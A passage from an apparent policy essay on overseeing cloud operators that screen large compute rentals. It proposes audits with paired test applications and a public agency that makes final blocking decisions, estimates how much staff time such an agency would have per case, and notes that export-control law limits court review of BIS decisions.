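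Gatekeepers themselves need oversight. Van Loo describes how the CFPB criticized credit reporting agencies for poorly monitoring the companies that supplied their data, and found improvements two years later. Inspectors of cloud operators could go further and use the shell-company researchers' method, sending pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in whether the applicant competes with the operator. If the operator refused competitors more often, it would need to explain why.

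The strongest safeguard is to have a public agency, rather than the operator, make the final decision on whether to block a large rental. The operator would report the facts and perhaps pause the rental for a few days. This would give the government more information about customers, but identity and compute use raise the fewest constitutional problems of any customer details.

The agency could cope only if the rule covered few customers. If operators referred 3 percent of 2,000 very large customers each year, ten officials would have 60 cases and about seven working weeks of staff time for each. If the rule covered 2 million ordinary accounts, the same rate would leave about 18 minutes per case, and the agency would probably approve whatever the operator recommended.

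The law the agency acts under also matters. BIS is an obvious candidate, but US export-control law exempts most of its decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A startup that BIS refused under those rules would have little chance to challenge the decision in court unless Congress wrote a right of appeal into the compute law.
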